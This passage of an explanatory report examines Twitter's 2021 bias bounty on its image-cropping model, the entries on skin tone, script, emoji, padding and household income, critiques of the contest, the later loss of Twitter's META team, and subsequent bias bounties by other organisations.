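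HALT AI also reported that the model sometimes cropped out people with dark skin. Collier (2021), in *Twitter's racist algorithm is also ageist, ableist and Islamaphobic, researchers find*, adds people who wore headscarves, for religious or other reasons, and describes the software as having "learned to ignore" all these groups. That description is too strong, because a model can crop someone out of every photo by ranking them second each time, without ignoring them. A headscarf also covers the hair, so comparing people who wear one with bareheaded people cannot by itself separate the effect of the scarf from the effect of hidden hair.

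### English, Arabic and the width of words

Roya Pakzad, founder of the technology and human rights non-profit Taraaz, won third prize. She translated the text of memes from English into Arabic and found that the model favoured the English. The Next Web's *Twitter's image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021) describes the finding more broadly, as a preference for Latin scripts over Arabic.

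Translating a caption keeps its meaning but changes its appearance, which the cropping model responds to. An Arabic version may be shorter than the English one or have thinner strokes, and either could lower its score. The preference for English would still be a problem for people who write in Arabic, but its cause affects how to fix it and how far the result applies to other fonts and layouts.

An entry that won none of the five prizes addressed the question of length. mattjdavis took 530 common English words, translated them into 11 other languages with Microsoft's translation software, and placed words from two languages in each image. The model was run on at least 500 images for each of the 66 language pairs. In the first round, it strongly favored English over some languages and strongly favored others over English. However, the words varied a good deal in width, with Tamil words tending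 to be long and Chinese and Arabic words short.

For the second round, mattjdavis built nonsense words by adding random characters from each language until the string was at least 175 pixels wide. English now beat every language except Tamil and the three others written in Latin letters (Spanish, Vietnamese and Swahili). So width had contributed to the first result, but a preference for Latin script remained after the correction.

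The entry reports a p-value of 0.016 for that preference, meaning that a gap this large would be unusual if script made no difference. The calculation treats the pairings as independent, but each language appears in 11 of them, so the evidence is weaker than the figure implies. Tamil also complicates the description of this as a Western bias, because the model favored it nearly as much as the Latin scripts even at equal width. The entry attributes this only to something in the look of the script. Still, this unplaced entry addressed an objection that applies to Pakzad's prize-winning one, and the two together make a stronger case than either does alone.

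### Emoji and padding

Vincenzo di Cicco, a software engineer, won the prize for the most innovative entry by testing emoji. Many emoji of people come in several skin tones, and swapping one for another changes almost nothing but the colour, which makes this a cleaner counterfactual test than altering a realistic face. The Next Web reports that emoji with lighter skin were more likely to end up in the crop.

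That control made the test less realistic, since the model may respond differently to a small, flat drawing than to a photograph of a face. The background could also matter, because a pale emoji stands out on black and a dark one on white. The direct harm was probably small. Emoji typed into a tweet are text and never went through the cropping model, so it could only crop out emoji inside pictures, such as screenshots and memes. The entry is more useful as a sign that the preference for light skin did not depend on photographic lighting or on who was in the picture.

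An anonymous entrant won the prize for the most generalizable entry by showing that padding, a border added around an image, could bypass the crop. A photo that already had the preview's proportions was shown whole. For example, a portrait 1,000 pixels wide and 2,000 tall fits a 16:9 preview exactly if blank strips at the sides bring the width to 3,556 pixels, though the picture then fills only 28% of the preview's width. A narrower border might change where the crop fell instead of preventing it, by moving the subject closer to the centre or further away.

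This entry concerns manipulation more than bias. Someone could pad a picture to choose what its preview hid, for instance by keeping an offensive part out of sight until a reader opened the picture. Users could also pad their photos to protect them from a bad crop. Padding required no knowledge of how the model scored faces, and it should work against other cropping software if the user knows the shape of the preview.

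### Poor homes, rich homes and Olympic athletes

The entries without a main prize included work on veterans, religious groups and people who write in non-Western languages, according to ZDNet. Several entries dealt with problems in the Global South. Verő, a computer scientist at Cambridge, asked whether the model favoured the belongings of richer people.

Verő used Dollar Street, a collection of about 32,000 photos from at least 264 homes in 50 countries. It sorts household objects and rooms into 1,046 topics, such as toothbrushes and front doors, and labels each photo with the family's monthly income. That figure is based on consumption, so it includes rice that a family grows and eats. For each topic, she took the poorest and richest quarters of the photos and joined them in random pairs, as the audit had done.

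Verő had expected the model to favour pictures of richer homes. It did for detergent, shampoo, books and spices, but it favoured poorer homes for floors, ceilings and interior walls. After looking at the pictures, she concluded that the model favoured logos, shiny surfaces, full shelves and clutter. Wealthier families had more branded goods, and poorer families had more cluttered rooms. This split between objects and rooms is only approximate, because wardrobes leaned towards the poorer homes and drains towards the richer ones.

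Verő had time to test only 31 topics, though these were the largest and contain about a third of all the photos. The experiment gives good evidence about what attracted the model, but its bigger weakness is that it gives rather little about who was worse off as a result. Few people post a picture of a poor family's floor joined to a rich family's floor, and Verő did not test what the model did with a single photo of one home, which a user would be more likely to upload.

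Gupta's *Twitter Bias Hackathon* describes a team entry that used pictures from the Tokyo Olympics. In several of them, the model's highest-scoring point fell on a spectator or an advertising board instead of an athlete. In others it fell on text, mostly the words "Tokyo 2020". The team also compared the original pictures with sepia and greyscale versions. Its findings fit the earlier test on red-carpet photos. Cropping to a billboard instead of an athlete is a fault in any case, but it is a bias only if it happens more to some athletes than to others.

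Judging by their own records, all of these were submitted to the bounty. Gupta writes that the team submitted its report and that Twitter thanked the team. Verő and mattjdavis both present their work as submissions. The HackerOne record for cyberqueenmeg's report on small businesses is dated 5 August, the day before the deadline.

### Speed against rigour

After winning, Kulynych wrote that his entry had plenty of limitations. "Unlike academic publishing, here I think there was not enough time for rigor," he said. He thought this was a good thing, because an entry that only hinted at a harm could still bring it to light early. If bias bounties developed as security bounties had, he argued, harmful software "would not sit there for years" while researchers collected proof. He accepted that the pace would produce some false positives. He thought the reward encouraged people to report as many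 possible harms as they could, as soon as they could.

Bias findings are harder to confirm than security flaws, which a company can usually confirm by repeating the attack. Repeating Kulynych's experiment on the same 16 faces would produce the same scores without showing whether the model favours slim people. That requires a slower study. A company that adjusts its model without one may be responding to a false positive, and may make the model worse for another group. Twitter ran little risk of this because it was already phasing the model out.

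Changing a picture and comparing the model's scores cannot separate the influence of the eye-tracking data from that of the network's design or the way Twitter compressed it. That would require retraining the model on different data. Some of the conclusions drawn from the entries went beyond this evidence. In Twitter's account of the results, quoted by ZDNet, Kyra Yee and Irene Font Peradejordi wrote that the biases seemed to be embedded in the model and were often learned from its training data. They may be right, since one of the gaze datasets recorded only young adults, which might explain a preference for young faces.

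The entrants also could not measure how often any of these harms had occurred on Twitter. They had the model and the cropping code, but not a representative sample of uploaded photos with a record of who was in each one and who was left out of the preview. The rubric still asked them to rate likelihood. Verő's estimate that the income bias had occurred daily was a sensible guess, as was mattjdavis's reasoning that the script bias would happen often because so many images contain text.

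Kulynych's argument that bounties are fast is most convincing when they are used to find possible problems to investigate. Twitter published its own audit eight months after users complained. In about a week, outsiders produced evidence, some of it weak, that the model also disadvantaged people with white hair, people in wheelchairs and people who write in Arabic.

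## How outsiders judged the contest and what followed

### Twitter's own verdict

In September 2021 Kyra Yee and Irene Font Peradejordi, who had helped run the contest, published Twitter's account of it. They wrote that outsiders had found a wide range of problems in a short time. According to Kucenko and colleagues, entries came from individuals, universities, start-ups and larger companies around the world, and some entrants had no machine-learning expertise. ZDNet reported that Yee and Font Peradejordi blamed the eye-tracking data for many of the biases, so they hoped that others who had used the same public datasets would improve their products too.

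Twitter's main lesson was that "we can't solve these challenges alone", which it presented as a hypothesis the entries had confirmed. The contest could hardly have refuted it, because the rules told entrants to go beyond the 2021 audit, so any sound entry would have counted as confirmation. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023), a study of how users test algorithms together, draws a narrower lesson from Twitter's post, that professional auditors can't foresee every problem. The entries on wheelchairs and Arabic script support this well, since Twitter's researchers had investigated the model for four months without testing either.

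Twitter also told ZDNet that it had not run the contest to find more things to fix in its product, and that it wanted to bring ethical hackers together, reward them, and learn what harms such a model could cause. This is odd for a bounty, since a company that pays for a report of a security flaw normally means to fix it, but Twitter had already removed most of the model and had little left to fix. Platformer gives the impression that the contest led Twitter to stop cropping previews, although the company had started testing uncropped previews months before the contest.

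When the contest opened, Tech Monitor's *Could bias bounty competitions tackle AI discrimination?* included advice from Andrew Cormack, who used to run incident response for the UK's academic network. He said organisers should be open about what they can change afterwards and how soon, because entrants may be angry about what they have found. Twitter's statement to ZDNet came more than a month after the deadline.

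Even if product changes don't count, outsiders can check the contest against the aim Twitter stated in its announcement, "to set a precedent at Twitter, and in the industry". To meet that aim, Twitter would have to repeat the exercise and other companies would have to adopt it.

### A low-risk target

The Algorithmic Justice League argued in a January 2022 report that Twitter had picked an algorithm that was fairly safe to test. Users had already exposed its faults, Twitter's researchers had published a study of them, the code was public, and the company had withdrawn part of the system. All of this is accurate. It doesn't weaken the entrants' findings, but it means the contest gives little evidence of whether a company would open up a system it still depends on.

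The contest carried some risk to Twitter's reputation. Tech Brew noted that headlines tended to focus on the biases and not on the decision to look for them. It also compared the contest with what other companies were doing at the time: Google had fired the co-leads of its AI ethics team, and Facebook had shut down research on the polarising effects of its News Feed. Platformer was less enthusiastic, pointing out that nothing Twitter had published was likely to prompt a full congressional investigation.

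Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that campaigns for responsible algorithms, praised the experiment but called its target a "relatively unimportant algorithm". The algorithms that ranked the timeline and targeted advertising, which had far more influence on users, stayed closed.

Twitter was also studying the timeline itself, and in October 2021 it published a paper on how the timeline treated politicians in seven countries. In every country except Germany, the ranking algorithm amplified tweets from right-wing politicians more than tweets from left-wing ones. Twitter volunteered this result, which was arguably more important than anything in the contest, but its own staff had chosen the question and outsiders couldn't run their own tests.

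Opening the timeline would also have been much harder. An entrant could give the cropping model a photo and see what came out. A ranking system combines guesses from several models, sometimes dozens, about what each user will like or share, so a realistic test would probably need data about real users. Even then, the cause of a bias might be unclear. For example, right-wing politicians may simply write in a way that draws more comments, which the ranking system then rewards. These difficulties are a good reason to start with cropping, but Kayser-Bril's objection still holds because the more influential algorithms remained closed.

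Paola Lopez, in *Power and Resistance in the Twitter Bias Discourse*, thought even the cropping model was less open than Twitter claimed. Entrants could put in images and get back heat maps, peak scores and crops, but they couldn't see clearly how the model worked. Kucenko and colleagues nevertheless class the contest as "open box", the League's term for programmes that give testers extra access. Both descriptions can be right, because scores and crops were enough to show a bias but not to find its source.

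### Who got paid and who could enter

Rumman Chowdhury had defended the contest partly on the ground that people had long done this work for free while companies benefited. The League made the same criticism of Twitter, which had given no reward or recognition to the users who first raised the problem. Dividing money among them would have been difficult. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* covers four user-led tests of algorithms, including Twitter's cropping, and its dataset contains 17,984 relevant tweets. But Colin Madland and Tony Arcieri, whose tests had set off the controversy, were easy to identify, and Twitter could have thanked them without paying them.

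The contest did not pay most of its entrants. The $7,000 in prizes, divided equally among about 30 entrants, would have come to roughly $230 each for up to a week's work. People replying to Jack Dorsey's tweet about the contest thought the prizes were low. David Barnard-Wills of the consultancy Trilateral Research warned in Tech Monitor that paying people less to find a bias than to build the algorithm creates an imbalance in the industry.

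Kayser-Bril gave an economic explanation for the small prizes. Companies pay well for security flaws because a breach costs them money and can get them into trouble with regulators. The people harmed by a biased algorithm usually aren't its paying customers, and enforcement against bias is weak. On this account, prizes will stay small even when the organisers mean well. Kucenko and colleagues say that very large prizes could attract many hasty entrants and more false reports. Twitter's top prize of $3,500 was too small to test that.

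Lopez was harsher, arguing that Twitter got more from the entrants than it gave them and that the contest helped the company stabilise its position in the debate about bias. The press coverage is mixed evidence for this, and it doesn't show what users thought. Some headlines were hostile, but The Next Web wrote that Twitter's approach deserved credit, and Platformer titled its interview "How Twitter got research right".

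Money was only one barrier. Shen and colleagues observed that bias bounties, like security bounties, rely heavily on people with technical skills; Twitter, for example, required entrants to supply code. Barnard-Wills added that the language of hacking might put off the communities that suffer most from biased systems.

Twitter said that some entrants had no machine-learning background, which partly addresses this criticism. But four of the five winners came from computing or engineering, and the fifth stayed anonymous. The number of entrants without technical training is unknown, so they may have done worse than the others or simply made up a small share of the field.

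Shen and colleagues suggested inviting ordinary users to report problems first, then having experts investigate the most promising reports. They thought Twitter's contest had in some ways worked like this, because entrants drew on what users had noticed in 2020. That description fits the results on skin colour better than those on wheelchairs and Arabic, which have no obvious precedent in the best-known user tests. For skin colour, it strengthens the League's complaint, because Twitter paid for the investigation but not for the original discovery.

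### Harm without a bug

Bogdan Kulynych, the winner, argued that algorithms often do harm because of how their owners designed them, and that a bounty is poorly suited to such cases. If a company's algorithm spreads clickbait because the company wants to keep people on the site, the algorithm is working as intended, and the company has no bug it wants fixed. Kulynych also thought that "bias" was too narrow a word for everything people might object to in an algorithm.

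In *Could bug bounties help find biased algorithms*, one critic argued that calling a system biased "pre-supposes that the system should exist". He gave the example of facial recognition, which could threaten people's privacy even if it were equally accurate for everyone. He also said that a company could use a bounty to make a harmful product look respectable.

Kulynych did not accuse Twitter of this. He called the contest "a huge step" and praised it for asking about harms, a broader category than bias. Yee and colleagues had already advised against saliency-based cropping, and a bounty could do little to legitimise a tool that Twitter was abandoning. The danger is greater with a system that the company intends to keep, such as the ranking algorithm, which Jutta Williams told Platformer "is something that can be saved."

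There are systems for which treating bias as a bug works well. Kucenko and colleagues describe a 2022 proposal by Ira Globus-Harris, Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, in which an entrant submits a group of people for whom a model performs badly, together with a better model for that group. The company checks the improvement on data that the entrant hasn't seen, then uses the new model for that group and the old one for everyone else. If the group accounts for a share μ of all cases, and the error rate within it falls by Δ, the overall error rate becomes

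$$E_{\text{new}} = E_{\text{old}} - \mu\Delta$$

If the error rate falls by 20 points for 2% of users, the overall rate falls by 0.4 points. The company can base payments on the size of the group and of the improvement, and cap the total in advance. Paying by group size would discourage work on small groups, a criticism also made of Twitter's rubric. In a trial with 83 students in 36 teams, those who combined automated search with their own analysis did better than those who relied on algorithms alone.

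This method needs a right answer for every case. A lender can check whether a borrower repaid a loan, but nobody can look up the correct crop of a photo. Twitter would first have had to decide what a good crop was, and Kulynych's objection is about decisions of that kind. The method also can't repair a model when the available data leave people out.

By 2023 two of Twitter's organisers, Yee and Font Peradejordi, had become more critical. They helped write the workshop study on queer people's views of bias bounties, which describes a conflict of interest when companies run bounties on their own systems and argues that bounties can't be effective unless the affected communities own them. This demand goes much further than Twitter's hope in 2021 that such programmes would "become more community-driven".

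### The end of the META team

Chowdhury told Tech Brew that she wanted to turn the contest into a permanent rewards programme at Twitter, but acknowledged that this would take a lot of investment. When ZDNet asked about another bounty, the company made no promise and urged other firms to hold their own, and it never ran another public one.

In November 2022, after Elon Musk had bought the company, mass layoffs eliminated the META team. Gizmodo found posts from about half a dozen members who said they had lost their jobs, and Chowdhury posted a screenshot that appeared to show her locked out of her work email. The Quint reported that Joan Deitchman, a senior manager, had confirmed the loss of the whole team, which VentureBeat's *Why Meta and Twitter’s AI and ML layoffs matter* also describes.

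Chowdhury said Twitter had shelved META's work before the layoffs, while the takeover was pending, including research on political bias that might have kept the company from unfairly penalising some viewpoints. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2023), where she had become a fellow, later quoted her complaint that people mistook scientific work on ethics for part of a "woke liberal agenda".

The layoffs explain why Twitter ran no bounty after November 2022, but not why it ran none in the 15 months before that, when META still existed. Chowdhury's remark about investment may partly explain that gap, and uncertainty over the takeover may have contributed towards the end.

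The Algorithmic Justice League had warned that a bounty is of little use without people inside the company who can assess the reports and act on them. It called these people an organisation's "digestive systems". Twitter no longer had META, the team that first graded the entries, so even a well-funded second contest would have had to start by replacing it.

### What other organisations did

The market research firm Forrester predicted that at least five large companies would introduce bias bounties in 2022. According to Halladay, it named Google and Microsoft as likely candidates. Halladay also reported that "a handful" of companies on HackerOne were exploring bounties for flaws in AI.

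Kucenko and colleagues found one new programme in 2022, run by a nonprofit, and five in all between 2021 and 2024. All five hosts were based in the United States, though the researchers searched only English-language material.

| Host and year | What entrants could use | Length | Prize pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2021 | The saliency model and cropping code | 1 week | $7,000 |
| Bias Buccaneers (nonprofit), 2022 | A dataset made for the contest | 1.5 months | $16,000 |
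| US Department of Defense, 2024 | A chat interface to an open-source language model | 1.5 months | $24,000 |
| Bugcrowd (security platform), 2024 | Set by each client | Set by each client | Depends on the biases found |
| Humane Intelligence (nonprofit), 2024 | Datasets for three contests | 1.5 to 2 months each | $9,900 to $10,000 each |

The search ended in the week of 18 to 24 November 2024, so the count excludes any bias bounties held in 2025 or 2026. It would also miss any invitation-only contest that a company kept quiet. Even so, Forrester's forecast was far off. In their October 2025 survey, Kucenko and colleagues still described Twitter as the only company to have held a bias bounty on its own AI tool.

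Two of the later hosts came directly out of Twitter's contest. Its organisers founded Bias Buccaneers, and Chowdhury went on to lead Humane Intelligence. Microsoft and Google, the two companies Forrester had singled out, took part as supporters, which did not require them to open their own models to outsiders. In an account on the website of OPSI, the OECD's observatory of public-sector innovation, Bias Buccaneers listed Microsoft and Twitter among the companies taking part in its first bounty. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, backed Humane Intelligence.

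Bias Buccaneers expected to hold at least two more bounties in 2023 and said it had soft commitments from major companies and conferences. A survey by Kucenko and colleagues found no sign of these later bounties, nor any published results from the first, and the organisation's website no longer worked. Humane Intelligence planned ten contests over about a year from May 2024. The survey covers three of the ten, and on that schedule most of the other seven would have taken place after the survey's search ended.

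Some of the later contests were only loosely bias bounties. Bias Buccaneers gave entrants 15,000 computer-generated faces and asked them to build a model that labelled each by skin tone, perceived gender and age. Such a model might help an auditor, but building it doesn't expose a fault in a product that people use. Humane Intelligence's second contest was about detecting extremist propaganda in images, and its third dealt partly with choosing sites for tree planting in India.

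The Defense Department's contest was closer to Twitter's. Entrants questioned a language model to find discriminatory answers relevant to the department's work. The winner, Keith Hoodlet, found that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that superior officers were men. The prize money could also reach more people than Twitter's. After the three main prizes, $8,000 remained, enough to pay $250 each to 32 people who passed a qualifying round.

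Some organisers tried to make entry easier. The Defense Department required no coding experience, and Humane Intelligence added a beginners' level and later a prize for a written argument. Even so, Hoodlet was a security professional, and most of the winners whom Kucenko and colleagues could identify across the programmes had quantitative backgrounds. Humane Intelligence's third contest, which offered the written option, had a somewhat broader group of winners, including people trained in ecology and economics.

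Few other companies could run a bias bounty as safely as Twitter did, which gave them reason to hold back. The lawyer Peter Cassat gave Halladay the example of a firm that uses another company's software to recruit and promote staff. A public bounty on that system could expose the supplier's trade secrets, and testing it might require real employees' records, whereas Twitter's entrants could supply their own photos. A bounty might also show that a company has to rebuild or scrap a model it relies on.

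Kayser-Bril thought bias bounties could be the way forward if regulators stepped in. The UK government and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology have recommended them in guidance, but that guidance doesn't oblige companies to open their systems.
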